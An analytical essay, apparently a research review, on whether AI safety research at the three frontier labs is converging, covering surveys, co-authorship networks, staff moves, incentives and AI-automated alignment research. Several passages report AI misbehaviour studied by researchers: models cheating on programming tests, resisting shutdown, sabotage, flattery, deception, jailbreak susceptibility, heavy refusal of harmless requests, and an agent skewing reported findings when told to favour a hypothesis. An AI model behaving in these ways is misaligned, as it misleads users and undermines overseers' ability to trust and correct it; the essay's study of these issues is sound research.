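The disagreement is largely about whether a lab needs these assumptions. If RLHF were a lab's only protection, the lab would have to assume that models can't hide bad intentions from raters. A lab that also uses monitors, probes and limited access doesn't need that assumption, because RLHF can still help somewhat while something else catches deception. The list therefore applies to people who think iterative alignment is enough, and there may not be many of them at the labs.

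The same list appears word for word in Arb Research's entry for inoculation prompting, where it fits badly. If a model in training sometimes cheats on programming tests, researchers using this method add an instruction telling it to cheat. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so the model is less likely to learn that it should misbehave in general. Researchers use the method because a little bad behaviour in training can spread. Someone who believed that training for good behaviour automatically prevents bad behaviour would have little reason to invent it. The reviewers seem to have copied the assumptions from the parent category without asking which ones this method needs.

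A lab as a whole takes an assumption for granted when most of its defences depend on it. Two assumptions from the list are good candidates. The labs expect the systems that matter to be language models or something close to them, and they expect progress to be gradual enough for lessons from one generation to help with the next. A sudden jump in progress or a switch to a different kind of AI could therefore undermine most of their defences at once.

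Outsiders have objected to the first of these expectations. Researchers on an agenda called "high-actuation spaces" warn that probes and similar tools won't transfer if later AI runs on a different kind of computational system, so they look for ways to infer an AI's goals that don't depend on how it was built. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, wrote in a footnote to the 2024 review that she doesn't believe plain foundation models, such as today's language models before further training, will be transformative. She added that if they are, it will be because they implicitly do reinforcement learning. Arb Research estimates that only one to ten people work on high-actuation spaces and only three on Kosoy's agenda.

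### What researchers say they believe

Surveys can test these reconstructions by asking researchers directly. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers collected from about 125 alignment researchers in the spring of 2024. The respondents generally didn't think that the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

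If most researchers believe the field has large gaps, it is not the kind of monoculture where people think their own methods are the only possible ones. But people can agree that something is missing without knowing what it is or changing their own work. The survey's creators also have a stake in this result, because their company, AE Studio, pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment.

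The respondents were also "impressively accurate" at predicting how promising the community as a whole considered different research directions taken from the Shallow review. They evidently knew one another's views well, but they may not have shared them, since people can accurately predict opinions they disagree with.

Interviews let people explain their reasons. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports one interviewer's conversations with 17 people about the main questions in AI safety. The conversations didn't all cover the same topics, so if five people mentioned a view, the other twelve may have shared it, rejected it or never discussed it. This is a serious problem for a study of assumptions, which people may see no need to mention.

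Low response rates can bias the larger surveys. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports an earlier two-question survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, of whom 44 (38%) replied. The organiser warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that the totals didn't capture the many caveats respondents had added.

In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, so some answers must have been far above the median. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* concluded that leaders and key thinkers in the field have "a wide range of views". Everyone surveyed was due to attend an event about existential risk, so people who think the risk is negligible had little chance of being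 included.

Wording can create disagreement too. In polls reported in *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, respondents disagreed about whether the field neglects non-human suffering. Some who said yes compared the field's attention with how much suffering there is, while some who said no compared it with how much most people care, so they could have agreed on all the facts. Wording can also hide disagreement, as when two researchers agree that "current methods will scale" but one means to the next model and the other means to a superintelligence.

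We can learn little from these surveys about how lab staff differ from everyone else. The label "alignment researcher" also covers a wide range of people. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) used a panel of 14 alignment researchers. They name four: a blogger, a researcher at a policy-focused nonprofit, a philosopher at New York University and a researcher on risks of extreme suffering. For a useful comparison, researchers could ask safety staff at each lab and outsiders the same questions, then report each group's answers separately.

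Until someone does that, the public statements of the labs' leaders can serve as a poor substitute, and they show a large disagreement. In late 2025 Arb Research recorded leaders' stated chance of an AI catastrophe as 25% at Anthropic, about 2% at OpenAI, and both "non-zero" and above 5% at Google DeepMind. The leaders may have had different outcomes in mind, and their safety teams may not share their views. But the twelvefold difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to explain by different definitions of catastrophe alone.

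The leaders were closer on when AI would fully automate AI research. Their dates were mid-2027 at Anthropic, March 2028 at OpenAI and between 2028 and 2035 at Google DeepMind. That shared expectation helps explain why all three labs want AI to help with alignment research. It also makes the plan riskier, because the labs will have little time to learn whether they can trust the automated researchers if automation arrives on schedule, and people will still need to do the work left for those researchers if it doesn't.

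## Who works with whom

If Anthropic and OpenAI reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is right. It is much weaker evidence if one lab took the idea from the other, or if the same researcher brought it to both. One way to look for such connections is to compare the author lists on published papers.

### What co-authorship can show

People who write a paper together have usually discussed its methods, so a network of co-authors shows some of the routes ideas could take. It doesn't show that co-authors agree. Christiano and Irving, for example, wrote the debate proposal together but reportedly disagreed about scaling up language models. A missing link is even harder to interpret, because two researchers who have never shared a paper may read the same forum every day or may once have had the same boss.

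In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Betweenness measures how often a person connects others. It is calculated by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between every pair of authors and counting how many of these chains pass through that person. If only one person has written with both Anthropic's researchers and Oxford's, the chains between the two groups may all run through her, and she will score highly even if she has written just two papers.

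Eigenvector centrality measures how well connected someone's partners are. It also works for institutions:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σ Aᵢⱼxⱼ,

where xᵢ is institution i's score, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to institution j, and λ is a constant that makes all the scores fit together. A university gains more from a partner with many well-connected partners of its own than from one that works with nobody else. A lab whose staff wrote papers only with one another would score zero, however many papers they published.

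Assortativity measures whether links join similar institutions more often than chance would:

r = (s − e) / (1 − e),

where s is the share of links that join two institutions of the same type, and e is the share expected if institutions ignored type when choosing partners. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Suppose universities and companies are equally common among the partners, so that e is 50%. If 54% of links join two universities or two companies, the score is 0.08. It would be 1 if universities worked only with universities and companies only with companies.

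### A network of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 project by social science PhD students including Anna Thieser, maps co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

Chains of joint papers connect 95.6% of the institutions. Assortativity, presumably calculated by type of institution, is 0.087, so universities, companies and nonprofits work together almost as often as they would if type made no difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but rank much lower on eigenvector centrality, where elite universities rank highest, and the students call the labs "surprisingly insular". People with several affiliations connect much of the network. They are less than 10% of authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, and most changed sector in mid-career.

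Some of these results follow from how the students built the network. They began with landmark papers and added others, partly by searching for work by prominent researchers. Each paper found this way shares an author with papers already in the collection, so the network was likely to be connected. The papers also average at least nine authors each, and one paper with many authors can link many institutions.

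The finding about bridges has a similar problem. An author with only one paper always has a betweenness of zero, because her co-authors are already linked to one another and no shortest chain needs to go through her. An author whose affiliation changes between papers must have at least two papers, so such authors would be overrepresented among the bridges even if changing jobs had no effect. Comparing them only with other authors who have two or more papers would be fairer.

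The labs' low centrality is more informative, but it mostly describes their links with universities. The write-up doesn't report how strongly the three labs are linked to one another, the figure that matters most for convergence. It also pools eleven years, so it can't show whether the labs have become more or less insular. Connectedness also depends on what counts as a link. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which records 323 events and links organisations to research directions, Anthropic is the most connected organisation.

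Readers of the project objected that 200 papers was a small sample. One noted that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar fellowships would bring the total to 400 or 500. The same reader suggested that fellowships might explain why universities look so central. A graduate student who spends a summer working with a mentor from a lab may list her university on the paper, so the university gets credit for work it had little to do with. The students accepted that this could distort the results and said they would check how many of their bridging authors were mentors or had fellowship connections.

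Another reader objected that the collection reflects what a few communities regard as the canon. The students had checked it against four reading lists, including a forum's list of its best posts and Boaz Barak's syllabus at Harvard. By contrast, about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. Thieser replied that every hand-picked sample reflects its selectors' opinions, which was why the students had asked for feedback. They had considered using citations but found them harder to interpret, because a citation may be a criticism. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort their picture of a fragmented field. They plan to compare their results with a larger and less selective collection.

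Like other collections built from prominent work, this one may leave out the people who would make the field look fragmented.

### The divide between safety and ethics

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination by automated systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics researchers work with safety researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used 216 keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author based on the keywords in that author's papers. Their collaboration network included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

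In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the safety community or the ethics community. Chains of up to five collaborations connected only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the community labels, such chains connected 21.5% of the pairs.

The 83.1% probably exaggerates the divide. Two people who write two safety papers together, and nothing else, both get a safety label, so some of the agreement between co-authors' labels is guaranteed. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between a person's label and her papers.

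Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of the 4,564 authors as "mixed" because their papers contain keywords from both fields. But the published percentages (83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers) are exactly consistent with every link joining two people classified as either safety or ethics. The calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the percentages don't show the links of mixed authors separately, though these authors are the most likely to carry ideas between the fields.

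The same percentages imply an assortativity of about 0.66, compared with 0.087 for types of institution in the 200-paper network. The two studies used different papers, and the labels inflate the higher figure. Still, the gap is so large that a researcher's subject probably predicts her co-authors better than whether she works at a company or a university.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1% of authors with the most links were on 58% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. They conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few people. But the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so a few prolific authors connect nearly everyone in this network, whatever they study.

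AI safety and AI ethics share many concerns despite a lack of joint papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers, found that both fields study opaque models, misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Both also try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, though ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose values those are. Researchers in the two fields have separately warned that it can be unclear what a test measures. Some ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, while some safety researchers warn that a probe for truthfulness might instead be detecting whether a sentence contains the word "not".

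But papers in one field rarely discuss the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 59 papers engage closely with the other field and combine its concerns with their own. None of these deals with robustness to attack, a subject of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. A language model assigned the scores behind these figures. The researchers' scores agreed with the model's only moderately at first, and agreed better after the researchers had read its reasons and changed some of their scores.

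The divide could leave alignment researchers with the same gap in their methods. Methods that involve affected people in designing a system are almost entirely absent from the safety papers. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics. Those with a technical background worked across disciplines less often than the others and tended to value research on people less. If all three labs recruit from this group, they may all miss harms that can be found only by talking to users.

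Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that merging the communities may be undesirable, because separate ones can pursue independent lines of inquiry. The criticism of tests, for example, is more convincing when it comes from two groups that seldom read each other.

### Direct links between the labs

Co-authorship networks built from conference papers can't show much about the labs, because they leave out most of what the labs publish on their own websites. Tracking where individual researchers move is more informative.

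Jan Leike has worked at all three labs. He spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling, then joined OpenAI in early 2021 (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). At OpenAI, he helped develop ChatGPT, wrote much of the company's approach to alignment and co-led the Superalignment team. He now co-leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (MATS biography, *Jan Leike*).

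His ideas appear at the labs in the order he worked there. Using AI to help people judge AI was central to DeepMind's 2018 proposal and OpenAI's 2022 plan, both of which he co-wrote, and it is also in Anthropic's 2025 recommendations. This fits the theory that people carry agendas between labs, but the ideas were public, so Anthropic could have adopted them without hiring him. Labs also hire people who already share their views, so a move can be a result of similarity as much as a cause of it.

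Like Leike, others have moved between labs. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A senior safety and policy executive announced a departure from OpenAI in July 2026, and *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) noted that several former colleagues had already gone to Anthropic.

People also move between the labs and the organisations that fund or check them. Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes a move from Anthropic to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs. Outside evaluators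 with a lab background know where to look for problems, but they may also share the labs' assumptions. No known study counts such moves by year, so nobody can say whether they have become more common.

Labs have published joint papers since the start of the field. Researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together in 2016. A year later Christiano, then at OpenAI, and Leike, then at DeepMind, co-wrote a paper that showed how to train agents from human comparisons and led to RLHF. RLHF, the most widely used alignment technique, therefore began as joint work, so its use at several labs is weak evidence of later convergence.

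A more recent example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, who included researchers at all three labs. It argues that reading a model's written reasoning is a promising but fragile way to catch bad intentions, and urges developers to consider how their training decisions affect this safeguard.

### Testing each other's models

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends this kind of exchange as a way to find blind spots that only one lab has. Such an exchange would help little in a complete monoculture, because both labs would use the same tests and miss the same flaws.

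Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sabotage, self-preservation, flattery of users and willingness to help with misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to help with requests such as making drugs. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models and found that they followed the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules, but did worse than o3 on some jailbreaks. On questions designed to make models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more things up.

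The results suggest that the labs had trained their models to handle uncertainty differently. The tests were more alike. OpenAI wrote that many of Anthropic's were "closely aligned with our own research agenda", and that the weaknesses the tests revealed were generally ones it was already working on. A few covered subjects that OpenAI didn't prioritise, including whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and "spirituality & gratitude". This is some of the best direct evidence of how far the two labs' methods overlap, but it comes only from OpenAI, and a company has reasons to say it already knew about its models' faults.

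One of OpenAI's tests also shows how a method can be suited to the models of the lab that made it. People had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI then ran the same prompts on Claude. Claude did well, but it may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. If two labs only exchanged finished tests, both could end up too confident.

Contact between labs can be risky for the people involved. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Korbak said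 the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the firings may make other researchers more hesitant to talk to colleagues elsewhere.

### Alike without working together

Labs that never write papers together still read each other's, so they see much of the same evidence and could all take up the same method after one impressive result. If they were completely isolated, they should diverge. Each would follow up its own lucky results and drop whatever had failed in its own experiments, like the gamblers in Hedden and Raghavan's example who keep separate records of the slot machines.

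The labs' work on sparse autoencoders shows both tendencies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both invested in the technique in 2024, and may have done so because it was public and both had read about it. They later disagreed about its value, possibly because they had run separate experiments.

Friendships also connect safety researchers. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find one in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the field, and that this closeness can lead people to mistake groupthink for truth. Many safety researchers also discuss their work on two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum admits new members only after existing members trust them. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that they were already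 working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

This journalism doesn't measure how much friends influence each other's research, but it does show why low co-authorship is weak evidence of independence. A researcher could learn more by listing the main methods at each lab, dating their first use, and checking whether a public paper, a joint project or a new colleague from another lab came just before.

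How ideas travel between labs matters because papers mostly report what worked. A researcher who changes labs can also tell her new team which experiments failed and why. If labs kept reading each other's papers but lost this kind of contact, they could keep adopting the same methods while learning less about those methods' flaws.

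## What pushes the labs together and what keeps them apart

The three labs would study many of the same problems even if they had no contact, because all three build large language models. Customers, funders, laws and AI research assistants could also make their work more alike. Most of the evidence fits more than one of these causes, so observations that could distinguish the causes matter as much as the evidence.

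### Shared technology

A chatbot that learns from people's ratings tends to flatter them, whichever company trained it. Researchers at different labs therefore face the same problem, and a fix that works on one lab's model has a good chance of working on another's. A lab that trained robots by trial and error would face different problems, such as robots breaking things while they learn.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that fixes found on one model can work on others. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten common faults, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small models from five developers. For every fault, the selected method also worked on a larger model, up to 4.7 times the size of the first. In two further experiments on much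 bigger models from two Chinese developers, the agents reduced ten faults at once.

Copying could also lead labs to the same topics. If copying is the main cause, a lab should start work on a problem soon after a rival publishes on it, even if its own models don't have the problem, whereas if technology is the main cause, it should start when the problem appears in its own models. Labs rarely say when they first noticed a fault, so an easier test would be to compare projects inside Google DeepMind, which also builds AI systems that aren't chatbots. If technology shapes the research, safety work on those systems should differ considerably from safety work on Gemini.

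Shared technology explains why the labs face the same problems better than it explains any similarity in their methods. In 2025 all three labs had language models they couldn't fully explain, but Anthropic traced circuits, Google DeepMind turned to simple probes, and OpenAI trained new models with very few connections.

### What is useful to a company

Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons for safety research: it can protect a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. RLHF does all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or give illegal advice, and it makes the answers more helpful. Debate isn't ready for use in products, so it does none of these yet. Delaney and colleagues therefore expected companies to favour RLHF over debate.

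Some safety research could cost a company money. An AI agent that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its goal persistently, and a safeguard against power-seeking might make it worse at both. News that a company had built a deceptive AI as a model organism could alarm people who didn't know why it had done so. After an accident, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent if its own research had revealed the weakness.

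Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of this analysis because they couldn't tell how a wish to prevent catastrophe would affect the choice between topics, so it describes what a purely commercial lab would do. They also already knew which topics were popular when they looked for commercial reasons, so it isn't surprising that the reasons fit, and their forecasts are a better test.

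| Topic | Forecast in September 2024 | What the labs did |
|---|---|---|
| Control | More work, if outsiders showed that it was promising | Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have teams |
| Honesty | More work, if technical results were good | OpenAI trained a model not to break rules covertly |
| Power-seeking | More work, if models began to seek power | Google DeepMind studied why models resist shutdown |
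| Unlearning | Somewhat more work | Anthropic studied knowledge that can be switched off, but no lab has a team of that name |
| Model organisms | Little growth, except perhaps at Anthropic | Anthropic has a stress-testing team |
| Multi-agent safety | Little growth | No lab has a team of that name |
| Safety by design (alternatives to deep learning) | Little growth | The labs' agendas concentrate on language models |

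The forecasts did fairly well, but they support the commercial explanation less than they seem to. Several were conditional, and anyone who guessed that small topics would grow along with the field would have got about four of the seven right. Team names can also mislead. For example, Google DeepMind has had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team, and some of its work probably matters for safety, although the team doesn't describe it that way.

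Research on model organisms is the most informative case, because Anthropic pioneered it despite commercial reasons not to. Delaney and colleagues accepted that this research might continue "even if it seems to be against the incentives". So commercial interest can't be the only thing that decides what a lab studies.

The labs may have taken up research on control and power-seeking simply because their models had become more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues expected growing danger to strengthen the commercial case for this research too, so either concern about danger or the pursuit of profit could explain the change. If the labs adopted a safeguard that customers disliked, concern about danger would be the better explanation.

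Chen and colleagues' experiments show how a product requirement can rule out a method. On one of the large models, the agents' highest-scoring method beat the eventual winner on nine of ten faults. The experiment's rules excluded it because the retrained model refused more harmless requests than before. The rules excluded 73 methods in that experiment, 69 of them at least partly because of such refusals. Labs that want helpful models will all avoid such methods, and they may be right to, since a model that refuses every request is useless even if it is safe.

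Theory may also have declined because people who expect powerful AI soon prefer methods that produce results quickly, whoever employs them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sells no chatbot, but it also moved away from agent foundations. Delaney and colleagues quote its explanation that it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. Comparing the labs with nonprofits whose staff expect powerful AI equally soon could help test this explanation. If both groups dropped theory at about the same rate, pressure to sell products probably wasn't the main reason.

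### Funders and training programmes

Researchers in a field that depends on one funder may come to share that funder's tastes. They learn which proposals succeed and write more like them, and people with different ideas go into other work.

From 2019 to 2026, 120 safety papers at the three big machine-learning conferences named Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund comes next with 10, and the Future of Life Institute has 8. These are minimum figures because the search covered only part of each paper's acknowledgements.

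But 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. The share of safety papers linked to the established safety organisations and funders has also fallen as outsiders join the field, from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16%, in 2026. Open Philanthropy may strongly influence people who depend on grants, but most people who write safety papers for these conferences don't seem to depend on them.

One funder can also support many approaches. Sorting the 120 papers by topic and comparing them with the rest would show whether Open Philanthropy's choices are unusually narrow. Even if they are, the labs pay for their own research, so outside money would mainly affect them through the people they hire.

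Fellowships probably spread a lab's research style, since mentors from the lab will tend to suggest problems and methods it already favours. If the lab then hires the fellow, it gains someone who already works in its style. Chen did the research on automated researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with a co-author from the company.

In a 2024 study of the field's culture, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions hold together a community that shares moral convictions and ideas about what counts as knowledge. Newcomers may therefore absorb the community's assumptions well before they apply for a fellowship or a job.

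Fellows' work could resemble their mentors' even without any teaching, because people who already find RLHF or interpretability exciting are more likely to apply to work with a mentor who studies it. To separate selection from training, a programme could compare the later work of applicants it only just accepted with that of applicants it only just rejected. The two groups should start with similar interests, so if the fellows' work resembled the mentors' much more closely than the rejected applicants' work did, the training probably made the difference.

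### Law and imitation

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways organisations in the same field become alike. Governments and powerful partners put pressure on them, they copy one another when they are unsure what to do, and their staff bring the same professional standards from the same schools and networks.

Any of the three causes could explain the similarity between the labs' safety frameworks. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards as those abilities grew. OpenAI published a similar policy later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. They may have copied Anthropic, or they may have been responding to the UK government, which described such policies as good practice in October 2023, after Anthropic's came out and before OpenAI's. The policies' writers also belonged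 to overlapping professional circles, so the dates alone can't show which cause mattered most.

The texts of the labs' frameworks might show why the frameworks are similar. If government pressure was the main cause, the frameworks should agree mostly on what governments asked for. If the labs copied one another, the frameworks should also share details that no government requested, such as thresholds or unusual phrases. Shared professional standards are harder to detect, but they would be a plausible explanation if the frameworks agreed in substance and differed in wording.

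Frameworks like these affect research because a company that promises to test for dangerous abilities needs tests. The EU's AI Act also requires safety evaluations for some general-purpose AI. Delaney and colleagues think companies will want to develop the tests themselves, partly because they know technical details that outsiders don't, and partly because they could design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

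Regulation can broaden the research at each lab while making the labs more alike. The EU's right to have personal data erased gives companies a reason to study unlearning, and rules that require explainable decisions give them a reason to study interpretability. If a lab that had neglected both subjects took them up to comply, its research would become broader and more like that of its rivals.

Voluntary agreements could have a similar effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (led by Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a shared list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from all three labs. The list is long and includes tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A lab that worked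 on all of it would have a much broader research program than any lab has now. The document reports "a high level of expert agreement", though people who disagree strongly with a consensus are less likely to help write it.

Competition can also keep every lab at the same low standard of evidence. Navaie points out that the first organisation to adopt stricter standards would be at a disadvantage. A lab that pays outsiders to check its safety claims loses time and may have to reveal embarrassing results, while its rivals do neither. Nine of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study discussed remaining risks or uncertainty. Fewer followed the practices that take more effort: four reported worst-case results or results under attack, and one met the standard for openness.

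If labs hold back because going first would put them at a disadvantage, they should welcome a rule that applies to all of them. Labs that also oppose such a rule probably think the checks aren't worth having.

### When AI does the research

AI could narrow research in two ways. Researchers who ask the same model for ideas may get the same ideas. AI also makes the fastest progress on problems where a computer can measure success, so other problems may get a smaller share of the work even if nobody decides to neglect them.

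The largest study of AI's effect on the range of research covers the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 and found 310,957 that used AI. A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, and for each batch of papers the team calculated

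extent = max |pᵢ − c|,

where pᵢ is the embedding of paper i and c is the average of them all. The extent is the distance from the centre to the most unusual paper. It was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't.

A single unusual paper can change this measure, but the AI papers also had lower entropy, and their extent was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI study cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI study, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other.

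Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Scientists may therefore narrow their field as a whole by doing what helps their own careers.

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cluster on topics with plentiful data, while a topic's earlier impact and its priority for funders made almost no difference. They can't fully establish cause and effect, because scientists who adopt AI may already have preferred popular, data-rich subjects. They also left out computer science, so their results are only indirect evidence about alignment research.

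AI tools can also broaden what scientists study. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which are slow and expensive to find by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so scientists turned towards less-studied proteins. Early drug development has not shifted in the same way so far.

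The two studies are consistent if AI's effect on the range of research depends on where data are available. Most AI tools need data and draw scientists to subjects that already have them, while AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. If alignment research works the same way, AI that improves scores on existing tests will probably concentrate research, while AI that builds tests for faults nobody can yet measure could broaden it.

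#### Do AI researchers think alike?

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents all analyse a problem in the same way. In an earlier experiment, 73 teams of human researchers had used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, twenty times each, and compared the results with those of twenty randomly chosen human teams.

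Each analysis involved up to 174 choices, such as which countries to include. For any two analyses, the researchers calculated

similarity = choices made in both / choices made in at least one,

which is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The table gives the typical (median) similarity.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | about 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
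| Claude Code | 0.38 | about 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Codex | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Claude's analyses were about as varied as the human teams', which counts against the idea that AI always makes methods uniform. Codex's analyses were much more alike. Codex used the same basic statistical technique in 95% of its runs and never used the main alternative that Claude often tried.

A Claude analysis and a Codex analysis typically had more in common (0.55) than two human analyses did (0.45). If Anthropic and OpenAI each handed research to its own agents, the labs could therefore become more alike even though they use different models. This is only a possibility, because choosing how to analyse one dataset is very different from choosing what to study.

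Varied methods also don't guarantee varied conclusions. When the researchers told Claude to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, the number of runs in which it reported support for the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Just giving either agent an opinion about immigration had little effect. A lab whose instructions favoured one answer could therefore get that answer from many different analyses.

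#### Uniform and personal advice

The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues shows how the type of advice matters. Each of 100 research teams has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on several others. A team can improve its strategy by experimenting, by copying a successful neighbour, or by asking an AI that advises on ten of the choices.

In the uniform version, the AI told every team to copy those ten choices from the most successful team. This reduced diversity, measured by the number of choices on which teams differed over time, by 25% on average. A team whose other ten choices were different often couldn't use the advice and wasted a turn when it might have discovered something. Teams with wide expertise risked losing the most. When they could explore fifteen of the choices unaided, the AI's early benefits often turned into losses by the end.

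In the personal version, the AI looks at a team's whole strategy and suggests the one change that would help that team most. Used in moderation, this kept diversity about the same or slightly increased it, and it improved results on tangled problems where uniform advice did harm. Varying the uniform advice by copying a random team from the top tenth didn't preserve diversity. So AI need not make researchers more alike, but the personal version assumes an AI that can predict exactly how each change would affect each team, which no real assistant can do.

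#### Automated alignment researchers

The most direct evidence comes from alignment research itself. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. They began with a shared literature survey, then proposed training methods, tested them on a small model, and posted the results on a shared leaderboard. They proposed 1,601 methods across the ten faults.

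For each fault, the agents mostly settled on one kind of training. Of their methods against flattery, 98% used self-distillation, in which the model learns from better versions of its own answers. Of those against power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues call the result for each fault "a method monoculture", though the dominant method differed between faults.

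They also sorted the methods into between seven and ten families per fault and divided the entropy by its maximum. The resulting score stayed near 0.5, falling slightly as the agents worked. With eight families, a score of 0.5 means the methods were as diverse as if they were split evenly among 2.8 families. But in three of the ten cases, the agents kept exploring to the end.

A separate test on flattery suggests that the agents settled on self-distillation partly because it worked. When Chen and colleagues allowed only ordinary training on example answers, the agents achieved at most 6% of the possible improvement. They reached 18.7% when self-distillation was also allowed, and 26.4% with no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single run.

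When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method for power-seeking did much better in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, but results for flattery got worse. So the agents' habits seem to have kept them from a better method for power-seeking, while leading them to a good one for flattery.

The experiments don't show that people would have been more original. The same judge scored the novelty of the agents' ordinary winning methods at 39 for flattery and 42 for power-seeking, and that of the human ideas at 36 and 41. Chen and colleagues collected only 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, about four for each fault the researchers chose, which is too few to compare the diversity of the two groups.

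The agents could have converged because they were copies of one model, because they read the same literature, or because the rules excluded alternatives. For example, the rules allowed each method about half an hour of training on one chip, which discouraged reinforcement learning. Giving the same task to agents from different companies, some without the literature survey, would help separate these causes.

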